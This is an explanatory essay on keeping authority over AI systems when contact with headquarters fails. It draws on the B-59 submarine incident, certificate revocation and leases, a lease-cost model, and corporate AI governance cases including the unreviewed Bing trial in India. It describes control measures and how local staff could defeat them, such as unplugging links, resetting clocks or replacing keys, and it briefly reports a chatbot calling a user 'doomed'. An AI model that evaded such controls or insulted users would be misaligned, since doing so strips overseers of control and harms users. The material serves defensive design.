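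A British commander still has to judge whether the government is gone. The historian Peter Hennessy has reported that one of the checks is whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air, which is useful because the broadcast does not depend on the navy's own transmitters. British submarines are also generally understood to carry no lock that needs a code from shore, since such a code could be lost along with the government. Britain therefore relies on the crew's discipline to prevent an unauthorised launch, and has accepted that risk so that an authorised launch remains possible.

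### What the crew of B-59 could hear

In October 1962, a Soviet submarine crew lost contact with headquarters during the Cuban missile crisis. Four Soviet diesel submarines had left the Kola Peninsula for Cuba on 1 October, each with 21 conventional torpedoes and one nuclear torpedo. The US Navy, which was blockading Cuba, did not know about the nuclear torpedoes.

Moscow broadcast to the submarines once a day at a fixed time, which was four in the afternoon in the western Atlantic. To receive it, a submarine had to rise to periscope depth and put up an antenna in daylight, while American aircraft were searching for it. Drent (2003), in *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea*, writes that at least one boat asked Moscow to move the broadcast to night, without success. After American ships forced another submarine, B-36, to the surface, it needed 48 attempts to get a report through.

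USSR Northern Fleet Headquarters' *About participation of submarines* (1962), a report written after the boats returned, attributes delays of several hours to a full day in receiving orders to American jamming. In the meantime, the crews listened to American public radio. Arkhipov recalled in *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, a 1997 talk, that they could tell from the broadcasts that the situation was tense. They learned how close war had been only when they got home, where an admiral told them that nobody had expected them back alive.

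To prevent a misunderstanding, the United States had announced on 24 October that its ships would drop four or five harmless explosive charges to signal a submerged submarine to surface. The State Department passed this on to the Soviet Foreign Ministry. Soviet commanders later said in interviews that the message never reached them, according to the National Security Archive (2012), but Drent writes that the captain of the submarine B-59 had received it through Moscow's broadcast.

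Knowing about the signal might not have helped much, because the small charges the Americans used to locate submarines sounded exactly like depth bombs, according to the Northern Fleet's report. Vadim Orlov led a radio-intercept team on B-59, which American forces tracked down on 27 October. The batteries were almost flat, the temperature in the compartments was 45 to 50 °C, and men were fainting from the bad air. In *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*, he compared the explosions to sitting in a metal barrel while somebody hit it with a sledgehammer.

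According to Orlov, after an especially strong blast the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to make it ready. Savitsky had failed to reach the General Staff and shouted that "maybe the war has already started up there". He then consulted Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and Ivan Maslennikov, the deputy political officer, and decided to surface instead.

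### Who had to consent

In the popular version, Savitsky needed the consent of both other officers, one agreed, and Arkhipov refused. National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016) tells it this way but warns that the details are controversial. Orlov mentions a consultation but no vote. According to Arms Control Wonk (2010), the three officers voted under a private agreement they had made in case they could not reach Moscow, which would mean they created the consent requirement themselves.

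Accounts of the official rule also conflict. The Russian journalist Aleksandr Mozgovoi, whose book Drent reviews, wrote that only a special order from the Minister of Defence could release a nuclear torpedo. According to the National Security Archive's 2012 posting, the captains had oral instructions to use the torpedo if an American attack holed the hull. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) reports that a security officer on another of the submarines, B-130, warned that the crew could not arm the torpedo without permission from headquarters. A captain who had not heard from Moscow could not fire under the rule Mozgovoi described, but could under the oral instructions, provided he judged the damage correctly.

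Later witnesses also changed the timing of the most dangerous moment, placing it after B-59 had surfaced. In the National Security Archive's (2022) reconstruction, American aircraft flew low over the submarine that night with searchlights and gunfire, and Savitsky thought the war had begun. He called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down from the conning tower. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called him back, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

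Peace News, summarising a book by the historian Serhii Plokhy, gives a slightly different account, in which Savitsky did reach the control room and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, and Arkhipov shouted down to stop them. Drent doubts part of the story about the gunfire, because the carrier aircraft named in some accounts had no machine guns. Of the men whose accounts historians have used, only Arkhipov was on the tower for the whole exchange, but in his 1997 talk he left out both the nuclear torpedo and his own role.

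In all these accounts, the captain was out of contact, believed he might be at war and called for his nuclear weapon. Most of them credit Arkhipov with calming him. Neither Orlov nor the later witnesses describe a formal two-person or three-person rule at work. If the later version is right, Arkhipov was useful mainly because he could see something that Savitsky could not. It also helped that he held the same naval rank as Savitsky and served on the brigade staff, so he was not an ordinary subordinate. He was on B-59 only because the brigade had spread its staff officers over the four boats. The historian Martin Sherwin, in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Revisited*, concludes that luck prevented a nuclear war.

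Moscow may not have learned of the incident for decades. The National Security Archive has published a draft report that the submarine commanders prepared in December 1962 for a briefing in Moscow. It describes the American pursuit in detail but mentions no incident on B-59, and the Archive infers that the commanders meant to keep it secret. A full report could have ended Savitsky's career, but without one, headquarters did not find out how badly its instructions had worked.

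### What to lock, who holds the key, and what silence permits

Locks suit actions that are rare, hard to undo and easy for a machine to recognise. Giving an AI system write access to a chemical pump meets all three conditions. Headquarters has to rely on training and rules to prevent careless use of the system, because no device can detect it.

Actions that make things safer should have no lock. As the table of two officers shows, requiring both people to act makes a wrong action less likely, while allowing either to act alone makes a failure to act less likely. At the island plant, two people should have to agree before the AI system gains any new power over equipment, but either should be able to switch it off alone.

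Headquarters can split a code between two people on the island who answer to different employers, so that neither headquarters nor the shift leader has to hold the key. Each half is kept in a sealed envelope. The two people could still misuse the code together, but headquarters would see afterwards that the seals were broken.

An order that takes effect when headquarters falls silent creates another risk, because someone may cause the silence on purpose. If 24 hours without contact unlocked the dosing pumps, an intruder who wanted to tamper with the water would only have to cut the satellite link and wait. The order should therefore permit only actions that would be tolerable even if an enemy had caused the silence. The site should also check by a separate route, as the British are said to do with the radio, before concluding that headquarters is out of reach.

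For the island plant, the result might look like this.

| Action | Control | What silence permits |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a pump or switch off the AI system | No lock; any one person may do it | The same as on any other day |
| Let the AI system read a replacement sensor | Written rule and a log | The crew goes ahead and reports later |
| Let the AI system operate equipment on which headquarters has tested it | Lock; two people with different employers each hold half the code | After 24 hours and a failed call by a second route, both may open their halves, for listed settings only |
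| Let the AI system control chemical dosing | Lock; headquarters holds the only code | Nothing |

The permission in the third row should be a short lease that ends when contact returns or after a fixed time, whichever comes first. Under the last row, the lock fails closed even if the town runs out of water. That is a serious drawback, and headquarters should tell the town about it before an outage so that the town can arrange an emergency supply.

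The crew should also test the split code every year and seal new halves afterwards. Otherwise the two holders may find out during an outage that a software update has made the code useless.

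## Web certificates and offline AI sites: permissions that expire

Nuclear forces had to settle in advance who could act if they lost contact with headquarters. Web security engineers have worked on the related problem of withdrawing a permission from people who may not receive the notice. They increasingly solve it with leases, which are permissions that expire at a fixed time unless renewed.

### How an authority withdraws its word

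When someone opens a bank's website, the browser needs evidence that the server belongs to the bank. That evidence is a certificate, a small file that links the bank's web address to a public key. The bank's server keeps the matching private key secret, and the browser uses the public key to check that the server has it. An organisation called a certificate authority signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the address. Browsers come with a list of accepted authorities, so they can check the signature without contacting anyone.

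A certificate can become unsafe before it expires. In 2014, attackers could copy private keys from servers affected by the Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A thief could still use the old certificate after the owner got a new one, so the owner also had to ask the authority to revoke the old one, which means declaring it invalid before its expiry date.

Certificate authorities have published revocations in two main ways. A certificate revocation list names all the unexpired certificates that an authority has revoked. The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) lets a browser query the status of a single certificate and receive a signed response. Either way, revocation works only if the owner requests it, the authority publishes it and the browser checks for it.

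### When the browser cannot ask

If the browser gets no answer about a certificate, it can fail closed and refuse the connection, or fail open and accept it. Web engineers call these hard-fail and soft-fail.

Failing open gives little protection against someone with a stolen key. A Google Chrome developer, writing in ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), compared a revocation check that fails open to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". To use a stolen key, an attacker must first intercept the traffic between the user and the website, for example by running a fake Wi-Fi hotspot. An attacker who can do that can usually also block the status request, and the browser then accepts the revoked certificate.

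Failing closed would stop this attacker, but it would also block many innocent users. Hotel Wi-Fi often makes guests log in on a page that needs a certificate, while blocking every other connection, including the one to the status service. ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) adds that if all browsers failed closed, an attacker could take down many websites by disabling one authority's status service.

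Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015), in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system. Every browser except Internet Explorer accepted a website's certificate when it could not obtain the revocation status, and no mobile browser checked at all. The researchers favoured failing closed, because rejecting the certificate would alert users to the risk and put pressure on authorities with unreliable services. They also pointed out that authorities could make it harder for an attacker to knock out the service by copying their signed answers to many servers. But this does not help the hotel guest, whose network blocks all the copies.

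A check that fails open is more useful when the attacker cannot interfere with it. Someone who emails a malicious program signed with a stolen key usually has no control over the recipient's network, so the recipient's computer can still receive notice that the authority has revoked the key's certificate.

At an offline AI site, the people who would benefit from a missed check may control the link. A field team that expects headquarters to withdraw a permission could leave the modem unplugged, and a check that failed open would let the team keep using the permission indefinitely. An honest team with a broken modem would also keep using it, without knowing that headquarters had withdrawn it.

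### From asking to expiring

Browser makers first tried sending out revocations in advance. Chrome began delivering a short list through its normal updates. An attacker had to block every update from the moment of revocation to defeat this list, but could defeat an online check by blocking it only during the attack. According to Mozilla's *CRLite*, Chrome's list included only about 35,000 of four million revocations, whereas Firefox now downloads a compressed record of all of them, using about 300 kilobytes a day. Firefox updates its copy every 12 hours and checks it without contacting a server, but a computer that has been offline for a month has a month-old list.

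The online status services have begun to close. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, switched off its service on 6 August 2025. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason, since the authority could see from each request which website a particular internet address was visiting. The service also took considerable resources to run, handling about 340 billion requests a month at its peak that year. Google's certificate authority postponed its withdrawal to 1 May 2026 after users asked for more time, according to Google's *October 2025* (2025).

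Shorter lifetimes reduce the need for any of these services. If a certificate lasts six days, a thief can use a stolen key for at most six days, even if no browser ever learns of the theft. In January 2026 Let's Encrypt made 160-hour certificates (just over six days) available to everyone. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, said that Let's Encrypt had no plan to make them the default, because many site owners had not yet automated their renewals. Most of its certificates still last 90 days, but it plans to shorten them to 64 days in February 2027 and 45 days a year later (Let's Encrypt, *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days*).

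The rest of the industry has to follow, because the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree common rules, voted in April 2025 to shorten the maximum certificate lifetime in stages. The maximum fell from 398 days to 200 on 15 March 2026, and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. In the Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), 25 authorities voted in favour and five abstained, and all four browser makers that voted supported the change. The proposers argued that a certificate records what was true on the day of issue and becomes less reliable with age. They also argued that status services depend on several parties acting in time, whereas browsers enforce expiry dates by themselves.

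One of the abstaining authorities, the Taiwanese company TWCA, thought 47 days was too short. In a statement quoted in AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*, it warned that websites unable to automate renewal might give up encrypted connections. A field team could similarly respond to short leases by replacing a managed AI system with a freely available model that never expires.

### When nobody renews in time

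A lease ends permission by default, so a missed renewal can stop work that was safe. Firefox accepts add-ons, small programs that extend the browser, only if they carry a valid signature. Almost all of these signatures depended on one certificate, which expired just after 1 a.m. UTC on 4 May 2019, according to Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019). Nearly all add-ons then stopped working for millions of users.

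Mozilla knew when the certificate would expire and had already generated a replacement. In *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report*, Saint-Andre and Miller (2019) wrote that Mozilla had not foreseen the consequences of letting the old certificate lapse. The expiry protected no one, since nobody had stolen a key or written a dangerous add-on.

Early renewal leaves time to fix such problems. Certbot, a widely used renewal program, replaces most certificates when a third of their lifetime remains, and those lasting less than ten days when half remains, according to EFF, the digital-rights group that develops it. A site with a 160-hour certificate therefore has 80 hours to recover from a failed renewal. Encryption Consulting, a firm that sells certificate services, reports that Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates for two and a half hours in May 2026. A site renewing a 160-hour certificate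 on Certbot's schedule could have waited that out, but a four-day outage could have lasted past the certificate's expiry.

### A policy file for an offline site

An organisation can make an AI system's permissions expire in the same way. A model that runs only in its developer's cloud does not need expiring permissions, because it stops when the link fails. A content delivery network, a company that serves web pages for a site's owner, is a close parallel on the web. *Fine-grained CDN Delegation* (2025) describes granting authority only for short periods as the simplest way to end such a company's authority, and notes that nobody then has to check whether the owner has withdrawn it.

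For an AI site, headquarters would first write a machine-readable permissions file that names the site and lists what the AI system may read, what it may operate and within which settings. Headquarters signs the file with a private key that never leaves its premises. The site's software has the matching public key and rejects any file that fails the signature check, so a field team cannot add a permission by editing the text. Since the signature proves where the file came from, a visiting technician could deliver a new one on a memory stick.

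Each file has a version number, and the software rejects any file numbered lower than the highest it has accepted. Suppose version 41 allows the AI system to operate a valve and version 42 withdraws that permission. Both have genuine signatures, so without the numbering someone could restore the permission by loading version 41 again. Numbering doesn't help if version 42 never arrives, so each file also needs an expiry date. The software stops applying the file on that date, even if no newer one has arrived.

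The expiry date works only if the site's clock is right. During the Firefox failure, users could install add-ons again by setting their computers' clocks back, according to a bug report copied in Ubuntu's *All plugins disabled due to expired cert* (2019). An administrator at an offline site could extend a permission the same way. The site therefore needs a clock that local staff cannot change, such as a sealed unit with its own battery. If that clock stops or jumps backwards, the software should treat the permission as expired.

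While the link is down, the software logs each action with the time and the policy version in force. Every entry includes a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the previous entry, so altering or deleting an entry in the middle breaks the sequence. The sealed clock unit keeps a copy of the latest fingerprint, which would expose an attempt to delete entries from the end. When the link returns, the site loads the current policy and then sends its log. Headquarters can check the log for actions that its newer rules would have forbidden, to see what effect the delay had.

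When the lease expires, the AI system should drop into a reduced mode that headquarters has chosen and tested beforehand. It might still display readings and draft recommendations but lose control of all equipment, which staff would then operate by hand. Permission to switch equipment off should never expire, for the same reason that it should have no lock.

The file is a form of pre-delegation, and it restrains only the software that reads it. At the island plant, a shift leader with the administrator password might replace the public key with her own, unless the key sits in hardware she cannot alter. Headquarters also has to keep its own signing certificates current, since a lapse there could disable every site at once, as an expired certificate disabled Firefox's add-ons.

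Resellers add another difficulty. On the web, a hosting company often obtains and manages its customers' certificates. *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025) explains that the owner of a web address then usually cannot revoke them directly, because the hosting company holds the private key. An AI developer that let a reseller sign its clients' policy files would be in a similar position. The paper concerns websites, but the remedy for the developer is fairly clear. It should keep the signing key, or give the reseller a key that expires quickly and covers only low-risk permissions.

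If headquarters has only a dozen sites, it can also telephone them. *How to design a Public Key Infrastructure* (2024), a proposal for a central bank's digital currency, recommends considering manual notice because the system would have few certificates, but warns that this becomes difficult when the recipients are numerous and unknown. A developer with a list of its offline sites could use a satellite phone or a courier as a second route, and keep the lease for when both routes fail.

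A commercial licence may run for a year because the customer pays annually, however often the safety rules change, so having an end date does not necessarily make it a safety lease. Before buying an AI product for a disconnected site, an organisation should ask the vendor whether the product stops working when its licence lapses, who can set its clock, and whether local staff can reinstall a model that the vendor has withdrawn.

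### How long a lease should last

A long lease lets a site keep working under rules that headquarters may have changed, but a short lease makes it stop work during outages even when the rules are the same. Headquarters can calculate a reasonable compromise from rough estimates of three quantities.

In an invented example, a remote mine uses an AI system to run its ore-processing plant. Halting the system costs C = $20,000 a day. Headquarters issues urgent policy changes at a rate of r = 0.01 a day, or one every 100 days on average. If the system keeps running under a rule that headquarters has replaced, the expected damage is H = $400,000 a day. The mine renews its lease constantly while the link works, so a lease of L days expires L days after the link fails.

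After t days without contact, the chance that headquarters has issued at least one urgent change is 1 − e^(−rt). For small values this is close to rt, which gives 3 per cent after three days. The expected cost of running at that point is therefore about rHt, or $4,000 a day multiplied by the number of days since contact. On day two it is $8,000 a day, well below the $20,000 a day for halting. On day eight it is $32,000, and halting is cheaper. The two costs are equal when rHL = C, so the best lease is

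L = C/(rH) = 20,000/(0.01 × 400,000) = 5 days.

The result does not depend on how long outages usually last. Let S(t) be the chance that an outage lasts longer than t days. The expected cost per outage has two parts, the first for running and the second for halting:

K(L) = ∫₀ᴸ S(t) rHt dt + ∫ from L to ∞ of S(t) C dt.

As headquarters lengthens the lease, the cost changes at the rate S(L)(rHL − C). This rate is negative before day five and positive afterwards, whatever the values of S, so a five-day lease minimizes the cost. The decision about day six matters only if the outage lasts that long, and the mine then faces the same choice whether such outages are common or rare.

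The distribution of outage lengths does affect how much money the lease saves. Suppose outages average four days and their lengths follow an exponential distribution, so that an outage is equally likely to end in the next hour however long it has already lasted. Then S(t) = e^(−t/4), and the expected costs per outage, rounded to the nearest $100, are as follows.

| Lease | Cost of running under old rules | Cost of halting | Total |
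|---|---|---|---|
| None: halt when the link fails | $0 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| 1 day | $1,700 | $62,300 | $64,000 |
| 5 days | $22,700 | $22,900 | $45,700 |
| 10 days | $45,600 | $6,600 | $52,200 |
| No expiry | $64,000 | $0 | $64,000 |

The first total is four days at $20,000. The last is rH × 4² = $64,000, because the cost of old rules grows with the square of the outage's length. Replacing rt with the exact probability changes the results little. The best lease becomes 5.1 days, and the cost with no expiry falls to about $61,500.

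A lease can also be too short to be worth having. In this example, a one-day lease costs as much as no expiry at all. Moderate departures from the best length add little cost, since a three-day lease would cost about $48,900 and a seven-day lease about $47,300.

A good reduced mode saves more money than choosing the lease length precisely. Suppose the mine's engineers can run the plant by hand from the AI system's suggestions, losing only $4,000 a day, and that this is safe under any likely rule change. The best lease length then falls to one day, and the expected cost per outage falls to about $14,200.

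The formula assumes that outages and urgent changes are unrelated. But an intruder who attacks the AI system may also cut the link. Headquarters would then be most likely to change the rules when the mine cannot receive the change. If that raised r during outages from 0.01 to 0.05, the best lease length would again be one day.

### If the harm is unknown or catastrophic

Headquarters will usually know C fairly well, because it can count lost production. It can estimate r from its own record of urgent changes. H is much harder to estimate, because it depends on faults that nobody has yet discovered.

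When H is uncertain, the calculation should use its average, which can be far above its most likely value. Suppose headquarters thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that H is $400,000 a day and a 10 per cent chance that it is $40 million. The most likely value gives a best lease of five days, but the average is $4.36 million a day, which gives a best lease of about 11 hours.

For a catastrophe, the formula gives leases too short to use. At $10 billion of damage a day, the best lease is about 17 seconds. Headquarters would do better to leave such a permission out of the offline file, as the island plant should with chemical dosing. Even a working link has some lag, and a single wrong dose could do the damage before any lease expired.

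Because H is an average, the formula can also treat a possible catastrophe like an ordinary loss. If running under an old rule carries a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of a $4 billion accident, H is again $400,000 a day and the formula again gives five days. But the mining company might not survive the accident, people living downstream never agreed to the risk, and the 1 in 10,000 figure is probably a guess. Headquarters should first set a limit on such harms, then use the formula only for permissions that stay within it.

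Halting may also be catastrophic, for example if the AI system controls a hospital's oxygen supply. A very large C gives a long lease, but if H is equally large, the site faces serious danger whether the system runs or stops. Headquarters should not make the site depend on the AI system until it has paid for a second link or for staff who can do the work by hand.

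## Company AI rules: a charter across business units and the Microsoft–OpenAI safety board

Many companies' AI rules are ordinary documents that work only if people follow them, unlike a signed policy file, which software can enforce. One multinational issued an AI charter to its business units, and Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint board to review new models. Phones and email worked in both cases, so any gap in what headquarters knew came from what people reported and to whom.

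### A charter for more than 50 business units

The multinational's charter set out principles such as explainability, fairness and privacy. It formally applied to every business unit, and each unit had to work out for itself how to comply. In 2024 headquarters was still building a way to check compliance.

Jafari Meimandi and colleagues studied the company from June 2024 to May 2025. The company chose the AI systems to examine, prioritizing those it used often or considered high-risk, such as systems for product recommendation, sales forecasting and ad targeting. The study left out systems bought from other firms. The researchers questioned lawyers and AI governance staff at group level, and data scientists and product owners in the business units. Midway through, they began asking for written answers before each interview, which let more people take part. They compared the answers with company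 documents.

The researchers presented the work as a learning exercise because people who expect an audit tend to become defensive. This probably made the answers franker, although the researchers could not check them against code or system data. Five of the nine authors work for LVMH, the luxury-goods group, so the company helped choose the evidence and write it up. Most of the findings are unflattering, so the company is more likely to have left out worse problems than to have invented these.

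Much of the group's guidance was advisory, and adoption varied widely. Each unit interpreted the guidance according to its own priorities and view of risk. The guidance's influence depended heavily on personal relationships and on whether someone in the unit championed it. Headquarters had limited knowledge of the combined risk from all the units' systems.

Teams that were willing to follow the principles also had trouble applying them. The group supplied tools for testing fairness and explaining a model's outputs, but teams often could not tell which measures mattered for a particular system. Some units tested for fairness, while others measured only performance. A decision made in advance, such as a required test for every system that ranks customers, would have settled which measures to use.

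Regions and departments differed too. Countries have different rules on consent and disclosure, so some of this variation was legitimate. But teams in marketing, forecasting and customer service also used different risk thresholds. Without a common minimum standard, headquarters cannot easily tell a justified local exception from neglect.

Strategy, risk, legal and engineering staff shared responsibility for oversight, often with no single route for escalating a high-risk project. A unit might deal with an incident without telling anyone else. This was a particular weakness because the units had developed more than half of their AI systems jointly with the group, so a fault that one unit found could easily exist in several others.

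### Visibility before control

Jafari Meimandi and colleagues propose a three-layer framework. Headquarters would set minimum requirements for everyone, including standard documentation, a checklist for identifying high-risk uses and a clear statement of who is responsible for what. A central team would supply tools, training and simple reporting channels, and units could tell it when a tool did not suit them. The units would apply the tools, monitor their own systems and report incidents.

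They advise companies to "prioritize visibility over control". Headquarters should know where the company uses AI, how it evaluates each system and who does the evaluating, without supervising every decision. This is a sensible first step, because headquarters cannot restrict a system it does not know exists. It also suits systems whose mistakes are easy to correct. If a sales forecast is too high, the company can order less stock next month.

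Visibility is less useful when the harm is irreversible. Like a ranger's diary, it also depends on people describing their own work honestly.

The researchers did not test the framework, so nobody knows whether it would reduce incidents. They observed that practice seemed more consistent where the company had defined responsibilities explicitly, and that teams were more likely to use tools built into software they already worked with. Well-run units may be better at both defining roles and following rules, so clearer roles may not have caused the consistency.

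At the time of the study, headquarters could see only the systems it had helped build and whatever else the units chose to show it. The charter gave it no way to stop a deployment.

### A board to review new models

Microsoft and OpenAI, partners since 2019, created a more demanding procedure, which Microsoft (2023) described in a submission to the UK government before that year's AI Safety Summit. The companies established the processes of their joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. They defined capability thresholds, and a model that reached one was to go through a review before its first release or its use in a product. Staff prepared detailed records of how they had tested the model and reduced its risks. Microsoft then ran a separate safety review of the finished product.

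The submission says the board reviewed several models, including GPT-4. It describes the review in terms of thresholds, records and tests, and does not mention any power to block a release.

Roose (2024) reported in the New York Times in June that Microsoft had bypassed the safety board, citing Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI. Kokotajlo said that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India, which some OpenAI employees believed contained the then-unreleased GPT-4. He had been told that Microsoft did not have the board's approval. He said the board learned of the test from a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and did nothing to prevent a wider release.

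Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied this, saying that the tests in India had used no OpenAI models and that Microsoft first released GPT-4-based technology in early 2023, after review. Microsoft reversed its position after the article came out. Shaw said that "after more research" the company had found that Bing ran a "small flight", a trial on a limited group of users, that mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4. The safety board had not reviewed the trial beforehand but approved it later. A reprint by the NZ Herald still carries only the denial.

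If Shaw's explanation is accurate, Microsoft's central staff could not easily tell which model one of the company's products had used about two years earlier. The inventory that Jafari Meimandi and colleagues recommend would have recorded the model. The safety board could also have compared that inventory with its list of approvals, though having it would not have stopped the test.

### How the news reached OpenAI's directors

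OpenAI's own board of directors, which oversaw the whole organisation, depended on the chief executive, Sam Altman, for much of its information. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an extract from the journalist Keach Hagey's book, Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the safety board had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the directors about the test in India.

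The New Yorker returned to the episode in an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) reported its publication on 6 April. Zvi's blog commentary *OpenAI #16* quotes a passage in which an employee took the director Tasha McCauley aside as she left a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had just briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that the incident "just was kind of completely ignored".

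McCauley testified in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The Mendocino Voice (2026) quotes her as saying that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Musk's lawyer also contended that Altman had released a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. An expert on non-profit governance testified that no board should accept such conduct, but his opinion assumed that the lawyer could prove it.

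The directors learned about India from a passing conversation, much as the Hudson's Bay Company's directors learned about private trade from men who had come home. Such tips reach headquarters only if people feel free to give them. OpenAI's standard papers for departing employees included a promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused to sign risked losing their shares. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million. After a public outcry in May 2024, OpenAI said it would remove the clause and had never taken back anyone's vested shares.

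### What remains disputed

Microsoft confirmed in its second statement that the trial used an early version of GPT-4 and that the safety board had not reviewed it first. The size of the trial is less certain. The New Yorker wrote that Microsoft "released an early version of ChatGPT in India", which suggests a whole product, whereas Microsoft describes a limited trial that mixed the new model's results with others. Even a limited trial can reach many people. If a search engine had ten million users in a country, a trial on 1 per cent of them would reach 100,000.

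Accounts also differ on who at OpenAI knew about the test. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), an Indian newspaper's summary of the New Yorker investigation, says both that OpenAI had advised against the test and that its leaders did not know about it at the time. Both could be true if the advice came from less senior staff. The newspaper may also have confused the test with Bing's public launch in 2023. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says Microsoft went ahead with that launch after OpenAI warned it of the risks. Altman could have concealed the test only if he knew about it, and the published accounts say that he failed to mention it but do not establish when he found out.

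In his first statement, Shaw said that a "predecessor" of the safety board had approved the early 2023 release, but Microsoft had told the UK government that the board's processes dated from 2021. The companies may have changed the board's name or membership in between. If so, a product team in 2022 may have been unsure whose approval it needed.

The harm the trial did is also unclear. Semafor found complaints on a Microsoft forum from Bing's 2022 testing in India, including one from a user whom the chatbot had called "irrelevant and doomed". Another user said Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. A customer service representative did not understand the complaint. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's web services, later said the chatbot had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type", then admitted his team had missed some cases.

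Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature in India on earlier models since late 2020, so the rude replies may not have come from GPT-4. Either way, the executive who needed the warnings did not receive them, although they were public on the company's own site. The forum representative could have passed them on, but apparently nobody had told her that Microsoft was testing a chatbot.

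### Advice, required approval and a physical gate

In an advisory review, a reviewer gives an opinion and the product team decides. OpenAI's reported warning about the Bing launch was advisory. In a mandatory review, company rules require approval, but a team that ignores them can still release the product. The India trial shows that the Deployment Safety Board's review was at most mandatory in this sense. A physical gate is stronger because the model will not run until the reviewers release it.

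| Kind of review | If a team skips it | If the reviewers are slow or out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The release goes ahead and nobody has broken a rule | The team decides without the advice |
| Required approval | The release goes ahead, and headquarters may find out later | Obedient teams wait and others may not |
| Physical gate | The model does not run | Every team waits |

The safety board's later approval of the India trial also weakened the rule, because a team that expects approval afterwards has little reason to wait for it. If the reviewers thought the trial had been safe, they could have approved further use of the model and still recorded the missed review as a breach.

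The public record does not show why Bing's staff went ahead. They may not have known that a small trial counted as a release, or they may have known and preferred not to wait. Microsoft had a reason to test early, because some faults appear only when large numbers of people use a product. Yusuf Mehdi, a vice president, said in February 2023 that "you can't build the perfect product in a lab", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*. But the reviewers could have approved an early trial with a limit on its size.

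A physical gate for such a trial could work like the signed policy file for an offline site. The reviewers' approval would name the model version, the product, the country, the maximum number of users and an end date. A team could not use an approval for 500 employees in one office to offer the model to the public in India.

This works only if the product team cannot run the model elsewhere. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023, according to the Lokmat Times, that a few teams inside Microsoft had access to the weights of OpenAI's models, though it did not say whether Bing's team was among them. OpenAI also trained its models on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft's administrators would have controlled any gate on those machines. For OpenAI to control the gate, it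 would have had to keep the weights encrypted and release the key only to approved servers.

*Scaling AI with Adaptive Governance* (Lanzolla, Pagani and Tucci, 2026) describes a stricter review at a bank that uses a statistical model to decide whether to raise customers' credit limits. The team that builds the model must document the data, the points at which a decision changes and the tests for discrimination. Before the model goes live, an independent unit reviews the documents, and internal auditors then verify that everyone followed the steps. Lanzolla and colleagues do not say whether software enforces this order. Even if it does not, the auditors are a second group responsible for noticing a skipped review.

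AI developers' published safety policies rarely provide for such a group. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the policies of 12 companies, and seven got 0 per cent for involving internal audit. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also 0 per cent, and only Anthropic, at 75 per cent, documented a similar post in detail. The scores reflect only written policies, so some companies may have auditors that the policies do not mention.

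### When the gate is too slow

A strict review can drive people to work around it. *Minimum Viable Governance for Generative AI*, a 2026 briefing by van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet from an MIT research centre, describes a global financial firm under the name FinCo. They interviewed 17 of the firm's leaders in 2025.

In late 2022 FinCo's employees began using unapproved AI tools for tasks such as drafting messages to clients and summarising reports. Executives feared data breaches and regulatory violations. They wrote a comprehensive policy, which took nearly a year and involved hundreds of people. They also set up regional committees that met monthly to review low-risk and medium-risk proposals, and a corporate committee that met quarterly to review high-risk ones.

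A year later, new projects had almost stopped. The policy was out of date by the time it was finished. One low-risk prototype that used no sensitive data waited six months for approval. FinCo had also built a secure internal chatbot that blocked outgoing internet traffic, logged conversations and masked personal information, but employees needed permission from both the legal team and a review committee to use it. Frustrated teams went back to unapproved tools, which spread more widely than before, and FinCo's board ordered a redesign.

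An invented example shows how quickly such a queue can grow. A committee can decide ten proposals at its monthly meeting, but 14 arrive every month. After a year, 48 proposals are waiting, and a new one will wait about five months, however simple it is. If eight of every 14 are low-risk and the firm approves that class in advance, only six a month still need the committee's decision. About 27 of the waiting proposals can go ahead at once, and the committee can clear the other 21 within six months.

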